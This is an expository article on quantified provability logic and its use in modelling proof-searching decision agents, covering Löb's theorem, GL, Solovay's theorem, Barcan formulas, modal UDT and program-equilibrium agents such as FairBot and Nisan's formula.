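# Quantified provability logic and agents that reason about what they will prove

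## Provability logic and what quantifiers add to it

Provability logic is the branch of modal logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. The theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers. The box formula □φ means that PA proves φ. The diamond formula ◇φ abbreviates ¬□¬φ and means that PA does not refute φ. Logicians settled the propositional version in the 1970s and found it unusually well behaved. Quantified provability logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃), and much of the good behaviour disappears.

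Decision theorists use this logic to study idealised agents that choose actions by searching for proofs in PA. Such an agent looks for a proof of a statement such as "if I take action a, the payoff is 10" and acts on what it finds. Because the agent is a program and PA can express facts about programs, these statements can be about the agent's own search. *A primer on provability logic*, a post for researchers working on these agents, traces the approach to a paper by Patrick LaVictoire and others about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma while knowing each other's source code. Propositional provability logic is enough when the list of actions and payoffs is fixed and finite, but an agent needs quantifiers to reason about every possible payoff or about all the proofs it will ever find.

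### Provability inside arithmetic

The language of PA has the symbol 0, a symbol s for "the next number", and symbols for addition and multiplication. Its axioms are a few basic facts about these, plus induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them. Every number n has a standard name, its numeral, which is n copies of s followed by 0. The numeral for 3 is sss0.

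Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a mechanical rule can assign each one a code number. Checking a proof is also mechanical, and PA can express the check as the numerical relation "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y". Putting "there is an x such that" in front of this relation gives the provability predicate. We write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that applies this predicate to the code of φ. Since □φ is an ordinary sentence about numbers, PA may or may not prove it, and it can itself appear inside another box.

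Martin Löb isolated three facts about this predicate in 1955, and nearly everything below rests on them:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

These are the derivability conditions. The first is a rule about theorems, easily misread as the implication φ → □φ, which PA does not prove in general (a true sentence may have no proof). The second reflects how two proofs can be joined into a longer one. The third is the first condition formalized inside PA.

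The other tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ C(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's own code. When C(x) is "the sentence with code x has no proof", the lemma yields a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the first derivability condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent PA does not prove G. People often read G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against relying on this reading, since the lemma gives only a provable equivalence between two sentences, not sameness of meaning. The equivalence is enough for agents, because it allows a program's definition to refer to proofs about that same program.

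Löb's theorem is that PA proves □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A") only when PA already proves A. PA therefore doesn't prove every sentence of this form, even though they are all true because PA's theorems are true.

Suppose a program goes through all PA proofs in order and halts if it finds a proof that it halts. Let H be the sentence "this program halts". PA proves H ↔ □H, and therefore □H → H. By Löb's theorem PA proves H, so the program halts. This is surprising, because the setup seems equally compatible with the program running forever. The same argument shows that PA proves every sentence it can prove equivalent to its own provability, which answers a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952.

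The proof is short and its pattern comes back whenever an agent reasons about its own proofs. Suppose PA proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. The first two derivability conditions, applied to the left-to-right half, give □B → (□□B → □A).
3. The third condition gives □B → □□B, so PA proves □B → □A.
4. Together with the assumption □A → A, this gives □B → A.
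5. But □B → A is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so PA proves B. Then PA proves □B, and by step 4 it proves A.

Let A be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ then means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only if PA proves ⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The logic GL

GL, named for Gödel and Löb, collects these facts in a language with no arithmetic in it. Its formulas contain letters p, q, … that stand for whole sentences, the usual connectives, and the box. The axioms are:

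- all propositional tautologies;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in the form that PA itself can prove.

GL has two rules of inference: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. The third derivability condition, □A → □□A, is not listed as an axiom because it follows from the Löb axiom in GL. The formula □A → A is left out because adding it would make the system inconsistent. Its instance □⊥ → ⊥ would yield □(□⊥ → ⊥) by the second rule, then □⊥ by the Löb axiom, and then ⊥ by the first rule.

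GL has the theorem □¬□A → □⊥, which means that if PA proves that even one sentence has no proof in PA, then PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so "PA does not prove A" implies that PA is consistent, and a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that searches for proofs in PA can therefore never establish in PA that a search without a length limit will find no proof.

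A realization connects GL with arithmetic by assigning an arithmetical sentence to each propositional letter, leaving the connectives unchanged, and reading □ as provability in PA. A modal formula is a law if PA proves the resulting sentence under every realization. For example, □(p ∧ q) → □p is a law because PA proves it whatever sentences replace p and q.

Every theorem of GL is a law, because the axioms and rules match facts about PA that Löb had already established. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the converse also holds, so every law is a theorem of GL. The three axioms and two rules therefore capture everything that PA can prove, in propositional terms, about provability in general.

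The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* outlines the proof of Solovay's theorem. If GL does not prove a formula, then the formula fails at the root of some finite tree, in which each letter is true or false at each point and □A is true at a point when A is true at all points above it. Solovay showed how to simulate any such tree with arithmetical sentences, which gives a realization of the formula that PA does not prove. For example, □p ∨ □¬p fails at the root of a tree with two branches, where p is true at the end of one and false at the end of the other. By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S, so PA neither proves nor refutes S.

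Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, prove the same theorem in a different way. They treat the search for a GL proof as a game between a player who tries to build the proof and an opponent who tries to block it. When no proof exists, the opponent has a winning strategy. This strategy is a finite tree, which they embed directly in arithmetic.

The trees also make GL decidable, because a program can test a formula by searching trees of bounded depth for one where the formula fails. The definition of a law does not suggest such a procedure, since it requires a proof for every realization, and there are infinitely many realizations and no bound on the length of a proof. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2021) calls the result "a little miracle". The test can be slow, since the problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory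 required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but nobody knows a method that is fast in general. This has not mattered much for the short formulas that describe simple agents. The post *A primer on provability logic* mentions a program that works out what two such agents do against each other, quickly enough to verify the examples in LaVictoire's paper.

### Fixed points

The diagonal lemma produces self-referential sentences but does not show how to restate them without self-reference. In the propositional logic GL, this can be done for any formula A(p) in which every occurrence of the letter p lies inside a box. For each such formula there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). This B is a fixed point of A(p), and any two fixed points of the same formula are provably equivalent. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved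 this theorem independently in 1975, and the proofs include algorithms that compute B.

For the Gödel sentence, A(p) is ¬□p and the fixed point is ¬□⊥. The sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which can be expressed without self-reference.

A second example resembles the reasoning of an agent. Let q be "the payoff is 10", and look for a sentence B that satisfies

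B ↔ □(B → q).

So B holds exactly when PA proves that B would bring the payoff of 10. When the whole formula starts with a box, as here, there is a shortcut, which Kurahashi and Okawa (2018), in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*, list among the known facts about GL: replace the unknown letter on the right with ⊤, a sentence that is trivially true. The result is □(⊤ → q), which simplifies to □q. It remains to check that □q really is a solution, that is, that GL proves

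□q ↔ □(□q → q).

For the left-to-right direction, q → (□q → q) is a tautology, so GL proves □(q → (□q → q)), and the distribution axiom then gives □q → □(□q → q). The right-to-left direction is the Löb axiom. So B is equivalent to "PA proves that the payoff is 10". The condition "if B" inside the box has no effect, which most people would not guess from the equation.

Two extensions make the theorem useful for agents. First, it covers several equations at once, so one can solve for an agent's action and the environment's response together, even when each definition mentions proofs about the other. Second, uniqueness extends beyond modal formulas. If PA proves that an arithmetical sentence satisfies the equation, then PA also proves that sentence equivalent to the modal solution. An agent's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on how it is programmed, as long as PA proves that it meets the specification.

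### Variables under the box

In GL a letter stands for a complete sentence, so "the payoff is 9" and "the payoff is 10" have to be two unrelated letters, and a claim about every possible payoff would need infinitely many letters. Predicate logic avoids this by using a predicate letter P(u) for "the payoff is u". One can then write □P(u), but its meaning has to be defined with some care.

The formula □(x + x = 6) is true of a number n when PA proves the sentence obtained by replacing x with the numeral for n. For n = 3 the sentence is 3 + 3 = 6, which PA proves. For n = 4 it is 4 + 4 = 6, which PA refutes. The formula is true only of 3. The provability predicate applies to the code of the sentence after substitution, because the code of "x + x = 6" itself is one fixed number and would leave no variable for a quantifier outside the box to bind. The substitution is a simple computable operation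 that PA can define, and logicians often mark it with a dot over the variable. Kogure and Kurahashi (2026) give the definition in this form in *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic*.

W. V. Quine objected to quantifying into modal contexts because whether a thing necessarily has some property seems to depend on how one describes it. Provability does depend on how a number is described, but every number has a numeral and the convention always uses it, so the formulas have a definite meaning.

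The order of box and quantifier now matters. Suppose an environment pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, so that P(u) is the formula

(u = 10 and ¬□⊥) or (u = 0 and □⊥).

PA proves that there is a payoff, so □∃u P(u) is true. The proof is by cases: either PA is consistent or it is not, and there is a payoff in each case. But ∃u □P(u) is false, because there is no particular u for which PA proves that the payoff is u. A proof of P(10) would give a proof that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA cannot prove P(0) because P(0) is false and PA proves only true sentences. PA refutes P(u) for every other number. An agent that waits for a proof of a specific payoff will therefore wait forever, even though PA proves that a payoff exists and the payoff is in fact 10.

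The converse holds for any formula P. If PA proves P(u) for some particular u, then it proves ∃u P(u), and this reasoning can be formalized in PA.

### QGL, QPL(PA) and the Barcan formulas

The natural way to get a quantified provability logic is to combine GL with predicate logic, which gives QGL. Its language has variables, predicate letters with any number of places, the connectives, the quantifiers and the box, but no function symbols, names for particular numbers or identity sign. Kogure and Kurahashi define its axioms as those of first-order logic and all instances of the distribution axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and the Löb axiom □(□A → A) → □A, with a universal quantifier in front for each free variable. The rules are the two rules of GL and a third that lets us infer ∀x A from A.

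A realization now assigns to each predicate letter an arithmetical formula with the matching number of free variables, so P(u) may become "u is even" or the payoff formula above. Quantifiers range over the natural numbers, and variables under the box work as just described. A law is still a formula that PA proves under every realization. The set of all laws in this language is QPL(PA), the quantified provability logic of PA.

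The payoff example shows that □∃u P(u) → ∃u □P(u) is outside this set. Under that realization, the formula has a true premise and a false conclusion, so PA does not prove it, and one such realization is enough to exclude a formula.

Every theorem of QGL is a law, because Löb's derivability conditions and his theorem still hold when the sentences contain variables. Franco Montagna disproved the converse, which logicians had hoped would extend Solovay's theorem to QGL, by finding a law that QGL does not prove. He also showed that QGL lacks the fixed-point property. Valery Vardanyan then proved that QPL(PA) is not recursively axiomatizable, meaning that no computable list of axioms and rules generates exactly the laws.

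Two formulas about the order of box and universal quantifier come up constantly in what follows. They take their name from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. The converse Barcan formula is

□∀x φ(x) → ∀x □φ(x).

QGL proves the law that if PA proves a general statement, then PA proves each of its instances. An agent with a proof that no action yields more than 10 can prove, for each action, that it yields no more than 10.

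The Barcan formula itself runs the other way:

∀x □φ(x) → □∀x φ(x).

PA does not always prove a general statement when it proves each instance. The instances may have infinitely many separate proofs, one for φ(0), another for φ(1) and so on, but the general statement requires one finite proof that covers every number.

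## An agent with a finite list of actions and payoffs

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions, a1 or a2, and its environment pays 10 for a1 and 5 for a2. The agent and the environment (usually called the universe) are both programs. The universe runs the agent and pays according to the result. The agent can't run the universe in turn, because each program would then wait for the other forever, so it searches for proofs about the universe instead. Benja Fallenstein works through this example in the post *From halting oracles to modal logic*, with an agent that follows three instructions:

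1. If PA proves "if I take a1, the payoff is 10", take a1.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves "if I take a2, the payoff is 10", take a2.
3. Otherwise, take a2.

The diagonal lemma lets these sentences refer to the agent itself. The agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. Without it, a search for a proof that doesn't exist would go on forever, and the agent would never reach the next instruction.

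### From two programs to one fixed point

Let a stand for "the agent takes a1" and u for "the payoff is 10". By inspecting the programs, PA can prove one equivalence for the universe and one for the agent:

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u)

Substituting the first into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, PA proves it, and PA also proves □(a → a). The fixed point is therefore ⊤, so PA proves that the agent takes a1, which gives a payoff of 10.

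If the payoffs are swapped, so that a2 pays 10 and a1 pays 5, the first equivalence becomes u ↔ ¬a and the second becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a). Replacing a with ⊤ on the right side, as in the earlier shortcut, gives a ↔ □(⊤ → ⊥), which simplifies to a ↔ □⊥. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) lists this solution among several small cases. PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false, the agent takes a2, and the payoff is again 10. But PA can't prove that the agent will take a2, because it would then prove its own consistency.

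### One formula for each set of payoff claims

Modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, extends this design to any finite number of actions and payoffs. It belongs to a family of proposals in which an agent reasons about what follows from its own program giving a certain output. A modal UDT agent collects every payoff claim that PA proves, picks one with the highest payoff, and takes the action in that claim. It breaks ties by a fixed order of actions. If PA proves no payoff claim, the agent takes a default action.

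With m actions and n payoffs there are m × n possible payoff claims. Fallenstein's recipe for turning the program into modal formulas considers every subset of them:

1. For each subset, write a formula which says that PA proves the claims in the subset and none of the others.
2. Work out which action the program takes in that case.
3. For each action, join with "or" all the formulas that lead to it.

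Two actions and two payoffs give four claims and 16 subsets. Let the payoffs be 10 and 5, and let a2 be the default. Eight subsets contain "a1 pays 10", and all of these lead to a1 if a1 comes first in the order. Two more lead to a1 because they contain "a1 pays 5" and no claim that either action pays 10. The other six lead to a2. The ten cases for a1 reduce to a short formula, which cousin_it also gives:

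a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (□(a → ¬u) ∧ ¬□(¬a → u)).

Here ¬a means that the agent takes a2, and ¬u means that the payoff is 5. The universe also has a formula for each payoff. Every letter in the agent's formulas is inside a box, because the agent only reasons about the universe, but the universe can run the agent, so its formulas can have letters outside boxes. If we substitute the universe's formulas into the agent's, every letter is still inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem for several equations gives the action and the payoff.

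Payoff claims that are true only because the agent doesn't take the action are harmless here. In the original example, PA proves that the agent takes a1, so it also proves "if the agent takes a2, the payoff is 10", because the "if" part is false. PA can prove two conflicting payoffs for an action only if it proves that the agent won't take that action. It then also proves that the action brings the highest payoff on the list. So the agent acts on some claim with the highest payoff, and it receives that payoff because PA proves only truths. The search thus has the effect of a chicken rule (take any action that you prove you will not take) without a separate instruction.

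The subset recipe grows quickly. Three actions and ten payoffs give 30 claims and more than a billion subsets. In a shorter version, the agent tries the payoffs from best to worst and stops at the first provable claim, but this version still needs a finite list.

If any natural number can be a payoff, there are infinitely many payoff claims. Without quantifiers, a formula specifying which of them PA proves would need infinitely many parts, but formulas are finite. The agent also can't search from the best payoff down, because there is no best payoff. Even "PA proves no payoff for a1" would need a separate clause for every number. With a quantifier, this can be written as ¬∃u □(a1 → P(u)), but that is not a formula of GL.

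### Computing what agents do

For a finite list, a computer can find the action without writing out the fixed point. Once the agent and universe are both specified, the solution contains no letters, so we can evaluate it on a single chain of levels 0, 1, 2, … instead of the branching trees used for GL in general. The formula □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at every lower level. There are no levels below 0, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. We can think of level 0 as describing what would happen if PA were inconsistent.

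As the level rises, □φ can change from true to false once, and it never changes back. Every formula without letters therefore settles on one value, which is its actual truth value in arithmetic. PA proves the formula exactly when it is true at every level. Since the agent's formulas have all their letters inside boxes, its action at each level depends only on lower levels, and a program can fill in the actions from the bottom up. The three-instruction agent gives these results:

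| Universe | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 pays 10, a2 pays 5 | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| a2 pays 10, a1 pays 5 | a1 | a2 | a2 |

PA can't prove that the agent takes a2 because of the exception at level 0 in the second row, but a slightly stronger theory can. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves a formula without letters exactly when it is true at every level from n upwards.

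The same method determines the outcome of games between agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies players that can read each other's source code. Its FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at level 0, where every boxed formula is true, and at each higher level because they cooperate at every level below it. So PA proves that they cooperate. The same result follows from Löb's theorem.

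FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect without losing CooperateBot's cooperation. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second proof search needs PA+1 because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects at every higher level.

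These are all modal agents. A modal agent decides by a formula about what its opponent does against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, and every letter in the formula is inside a box. Barasz and colleagues prove that the outcome between any two modal agents is a fixed point of their formulas. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a Haskell program that computes this outcome. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI safety* that Duclaux and colleagues more recently formalized proof-based cooperation in the proof checker Lean 4 and automated writing cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

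Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the earlier program to modal UDT and tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box and leave a second, smaller prize. The program calculated that modal UDT takes its default action, whichever action that is. This contradicted a proof they had written on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof they found the error.

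Some natural strategies fall outside this framework. For example, an agent might cooperate if it proves that its opponent is unexploitable, meaning that the opponent never cooperates with a player that defects against it. This condition quantifies over all possible players, and Barasz and colleagues list studying agents with such quantifiers as an open problem.

### When modal UDT is optimal

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can get the best available payoff in a large class of decision problems if it searches for proofs in a strong enough theory. These are the provably extensional problems, where GL proves that agents with the same action get the same payoff. Provable extensionality is one way to define a fair problem. A universe that gives a payoff of 10 when PA *proves* that the agent takes a1 is not extensional, since two agents may both take a1 while PA proves this about only one of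 them.

For every provably extensional problem there is a number N such that modal UDT gets the best payoff available to any agent if it searches in PA+n, for any n from N upwards. The proof has three steps:

1. Each action has one true payoff. The statement that lists these payoffs is a modal formula without letters, and its value settles at some level, so PA+n proves it once n is large enough.
2. The agent can therefore prove that the best action brings the best payoff.
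3. It can't act on a false promise of something better. If PA+n proved such a claim, the agent would take the action, and the claim would be true because PA+n proves only truths. But no action brings a better payoff.

The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 pays 5. An agent that takes action 1 only if PA proves that it pays 10 ends up with action 2. PA even proves that action 1 would pay 0, because the agent would take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent. If the agent searches for proofs in the stronger theory PA+1 instead, it can use the consistency of PA as an axiom, and it gets 10.

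### Problems that defeat the agent

No single N works for every problem. For any modal decision theory, one can build a universe that pays an agent 5 for taking the action that the theory takes in that universe, and 10 for taking a different one. The theory therefore gets 5, while an agent hard-wired to take another action gets 10. The LessWrong user drnickbone came up with the idea, and Fallenstein formalized it in provability logic. These problems are provably extensional, so modal UDT solves them if it uses a strong enough formal theory, but that version of modal UDT fails on the problem built for it.

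It is unclear how much this should count against a decision theory. One reply is that the problem is slightly too hard for the chosen agent, so a rival wins by knowing more rather than by deciding better. This seems fair for a rival that reasons in a stronger theory. The hard-wired agent knows nothing, but it wins only because someone happened to choose the right action for it.

Outside the extensional problems, a stronger theory may not help. Suppose one universe gives a payoff if PA proves that the agent takes a1, and another gives it if PA proves that the agent takes a2. For each universe, some constant agent gets the payoff, but no modal decision theory gets it in both. At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so the theory takes the same action in both universes. PA proves that an agent takes an action only if the agent takes it at every level, including level 0, so the theory misses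 the payoff in at least one universe.

Games between modal agents have similar obstacles. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a player if and only if PA proves that the player cooperates with DefectBot. To do well against TrollBot, an agent has to cooperate with DefectBot, which is foolish. They also describe slow cooperators that defect at every level up to some K. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with these opponents once K is large enough.

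A predictor with a much stronger theory than a modal agent's can still fail to predict what the agent does. The post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows this for escalating modal UDT, which uses a stronger theory for each new search (PA+1 for the first, PA+2 for the second and so on), so later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. The post disproves both parts of Patrick LaVictoire's conjecture that, in simple universes, a predictor with a theory stronger than any the agent uses would predict the action correctly, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

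For the first part, let action β pay 5, and let action α pay 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 0 otherwise. The agent first looks for a proof that α pays 10. This search fails, because if the agent found such a proof, it would take α, and PA+100 would have to prove the false statement that it takes β. The agent eventually takes β because it can prove that β pays 5.

However, PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes β, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes β. PA could verify this, so the agent's first search would find a proof that α pays 10, and the agent would take α.

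The second part swaps the payoffs for α, which now gives 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β and 10 otherwise. To prove that α gives 10, the agent would have to rule out such a proof, and so prove that PA+100 is consistent. Its first search uses a weaker theory, which can't prove this. The agent takes β and gets 5, as PA+100 proves, but an agent that always takes α gets 10.

The post suggests a predictor that starts from PA and adds every true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. The consistency of PA+100 can be written in this form, as "every number fails to code a proof of a contradiction in PA+100". But no program can list all the true sentences of this form, so no program could list the predictor's axioms.

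## An agent that asks whether any payoff is provable

An agent without a list of payoffs can still ask, for each action a, whether PA proves "if I take a, the payoff is u" for some number u. If A is the agent's action and U is the payoff, the question is whether ∃u □(A = a → U = u) is true. Because the quantifier comes before the box, PA must prove the claim for a specific number.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that works this way. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, devised it with Vladimir Nesov. The agent has the source code of the universe and of itself, and follows three instructions:

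1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that PA proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first instruction is the chicken rule, which Nesov contributed. One query to the halting oracle is enough to check for a provable payoff for a, even though there are infinitely many possible payoffs. A program can search all PA proofs and halt at the first one that ends in a payoff claim for a, whatever the number is, and the oracle determines whether this program halts.

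### Newcomb's problem and the chicken rule

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, one box always contains 1,000. The universe runs the agent to predict its action, and puts 1,000,000 in a second box if the agent takes only that box. One-boxing therefore pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. PA can prove both claims from the universe's program, without using any facts about how the agent works.

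PA proves no other payoffs. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing pays 42. One action can't have two payoffs, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA proves only truths, this can't happen, and the same argument works for two-boxing. The agent therefore finds exactly two numbers, 1,000,000 and 1,000, and takes one box.

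Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "one-boxing pays 42" would make PA inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For the action the agent tests first, PA's consistency is enough to rule out a proof that the agent doesn't take it. If PA had such a proof, it would also prove that the proof exists, and so that the agent does take the action. For an action tested later, PA would also have to prove that the earlier test failed, which means proving its own consistency. To rule out a proof against the second of two actions, we have to assume that PA+1 is consistent.

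Without the chicken rule, the agent can miss the better action. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how this happens in a universe that gives a payoff of 5 for action a5 and 10 for action a10. Suppose the agent records the first payoff it can prove for each action, testing 5 first for a5 and 0 first for a10.

1. If PA proves that the agent takes a5, it also proves that the agent doesn't take a10.
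2. PA then proves "if the agent takes a10, the payoff is 0", because the "if" part is false.
3. The agent records 5 for a5 and 0 for a10, so it takes a5.

This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if it is provable that the agent takes a5, then the agent takes a5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes a5. The agent gets 5, and the claim about a10 is never tested, because the agent doesn't take a10.

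A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that the agent could ignore any action that PA rules out. Nesov replied that this is fatalism, because if PA proves that the agent takes an action, the agent takes it regardless of the payoff.

### Nisan's formula

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, rewrites the agent as a formula of arithmetic and gives the proofs in full. In the slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev treats such formulas as equivalent to programs with a provability oracle. Nisan's agent receives the code of the universe and a number that tells it which player it is. It can cooperate (C) or defect (D):

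1. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, defect.
2. If PA proves that the agent defects, cooperate.
3. If there are numbers a and b, with a greater than b, such that PA proves "cooperating pays a and defecting pays b", cooperate.
4. Otherwise, defect.

The diagonal lemma gives a formula that fits this self-referential description. No program without an oracle could compute the agent's action, because PA would then prove what the agent does, and the chicken rule would make the agent do the opposite.

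In symbols, the clause that compares payoffs is

∃a ∃b (a > b ∧ □[(A = C → U = a) ∧ (A = D → U = b)]).

One commenter objected that you can't quantify into the provability predicate, so the clause isn't a formula of PA and the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to it. Nisan replied that the clause is shorthand for the usual treatment of variables under the box, in which a function called Sub fills in the numerals for a and b before the provability predicate applies. The objection was right about the notation, but the agent is well defined.

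Nisan also considers putting the quantifiers inside the box. An agent with this clause would cooperate whatever the payoffs were, because PA would prove that suitable numbers a and b exist in every universe. If the agent cooperates, let a be the actual payoff and b any smaller number. The claim about defecting is then true because the agent doesn't defect. Similarly, if the agent defects, let b be the actual payoff and a any larger number.

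### Bringing facts about unknown numbers inside the box

To work out what the agent does, we have to reason about a and b without knowing which numbers they are. Suppose we know that a is not 1, and that PA proves "cooperating pays a". To conclude that PA proves "cooperating doesn't pay 1", we first need PA to prove that a is not 1. Nisan collects several facts that make such steps possible:

- **General implications.** If PA proves ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)), then PA proves ∀x(□P(x) → □Q(x)). The first derivability condition gives □∀x(P(x) → Q(x)). The converse Barcan formula moves the quantifier outside the box, and the distribution axiom then splits the implication.
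- **True equations.** PA proves x = y → □(x = y). Since PA proves ∀x(x = x), the converse Barcan formula gives ∀x □(x = x). If x and y are the same number, they have the same numeral, so □(x = y) follows.
- **True inequalities.** PA proves x > y → □(x > y). If x is greater than y, then x = y + z + 1 for some z. PA proves this equation for the numerals, and the inequality follows from it. PA also proves x ≠ y → □(x ≠ y), because one of two different numbers is greater.

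The facts about inequalities also require PA to prove that the numeral for a sum equals the sum of the numerals. Nisan proves this and the corresponding fact about products, then extends all these facts to rational numbers by writing each rational as (x − x′)/(x″ + 1), where x, x′ and x″ are natural numbers. Some true statements, such as the consistency of PA, can't move inside the box this way.

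### The symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma

Two copies of Nisan's agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. We assume for now that PA+1 is consistent, so the chicken rule never applies.

1. Suppose player 1 cooperates. Then there are numbers a > b such that PA proves that cooperating pays player 1 a and defecting pays it b.
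2. PA proves that cooperating pays 1 or −1. If a were any other number, PA would prove that a is neither of these, and so that player 1 doesn't cooperate. The chicken rule excludes such a proof. In the same way, b must be 0 or 2.
3. The only remaining pair with a > b is a = 1 and b = 0.
4. Cooperating pays 1 only if player 2 cooperates, and defecting pays 0 only if player 2 defects. So PA proves that the players act alike.
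5. PA then proves the same payoffs for player 2, so player 2 cooperates.

By symmetry, player 1 cooperates if player 2 does, so the players act alike. PA can carry out this argument but can't prove its assumption that PA+1 is consistent. In the remaining cases, the chicken rule makes both players defect if PA is inconsistent, and cooperate if PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. The players act alike in every case, so PA can prove this without the assumption. PA therefore proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, and both players cooperate.

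Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev pointed out that the result shouldn't need it. The facts about numbers inside the box also settled one of Nisan's conjectures. The agent only looks for proofs that C is better than D, so it might do badly if the two labels were swapped, but Nisan proved that it still reaches the outcome that pays 1 each. PA proves that C pays 0 and D pays 1, and the chicken rule prevents PA from proving any other payoffs, so the agent plays D.

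### One threshold instead of two payoffs

In a comment on Nisan's post, Alex Mennen proposed a clause with only one variable, under which the agent cooperates if there is a number a such that PA proves "cooperating pays at least a and defecting pays at most a". This works in some cases where Nisan's clause fails. Suppose defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays either 7 or 10, but PA can't prove which, even assuming the agent cooperates. Nisan's agent finds no exact payoff for cooperating, so it defects. With Mennen's clause, the agent can take a = 6 and cooperate.

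Mennen also considered all the sets for which PA proves "if the agent cooperates, the payoff is in this set". The numbers that belong to every such set would be the narrowest description of the payoff, but Mennen wasn't sure that PA would prove that the payoff is among them. PA doesn't always prove this, because the Barcan formula is not a law. Suppose the payoff for cooperating is 0 if PA+1 is consistent, and otherwise is the code of the first proof of a contradiction in PA+1. For each positive number n, PA proves that n doesn't code such a proof, so it proves that the payoff for cooperating isn't n. Therefore 0 is the only number that belongs to every set. But if PA proved that the payoff for cooperating is 0, PA+1 could prove its own consistency, because the chicken rule makes the agent cooperate if PA is consistent and PA+1 is not.

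### Real-valued payoffs

Rational payoffs add no new difficulty because each rational number has a standard name, and PA proves the true equations and inequalities between these names. Real numbers can't all have names, because there are more real numbers than formulas. An agent would have to use descriptions instead, and some are useless. For example, PA trivially proves "if the agent cooperates, the payoff is whatever this universe pays".

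*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post from 2012, points out that the order of two such numbers can depend on the agent's action. It also states that no program can decide equality of real numbers in general, even with an oracle. However, if a program can compute the digits of both numbers, a halting oracle can determine whether they are equal. The same oracle may not be enough if the universe also uses it to produce the payoffs.

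In the post's solution, the agent spends a fixed number of steps listing proofs of claims of the form "if I take a, the payoff is at least u", where u is rational, and then takes the action with the highest u. Any two different real numbers have a rational number between them, so rational lower bounds are enough to tell unequal payoffs apart.

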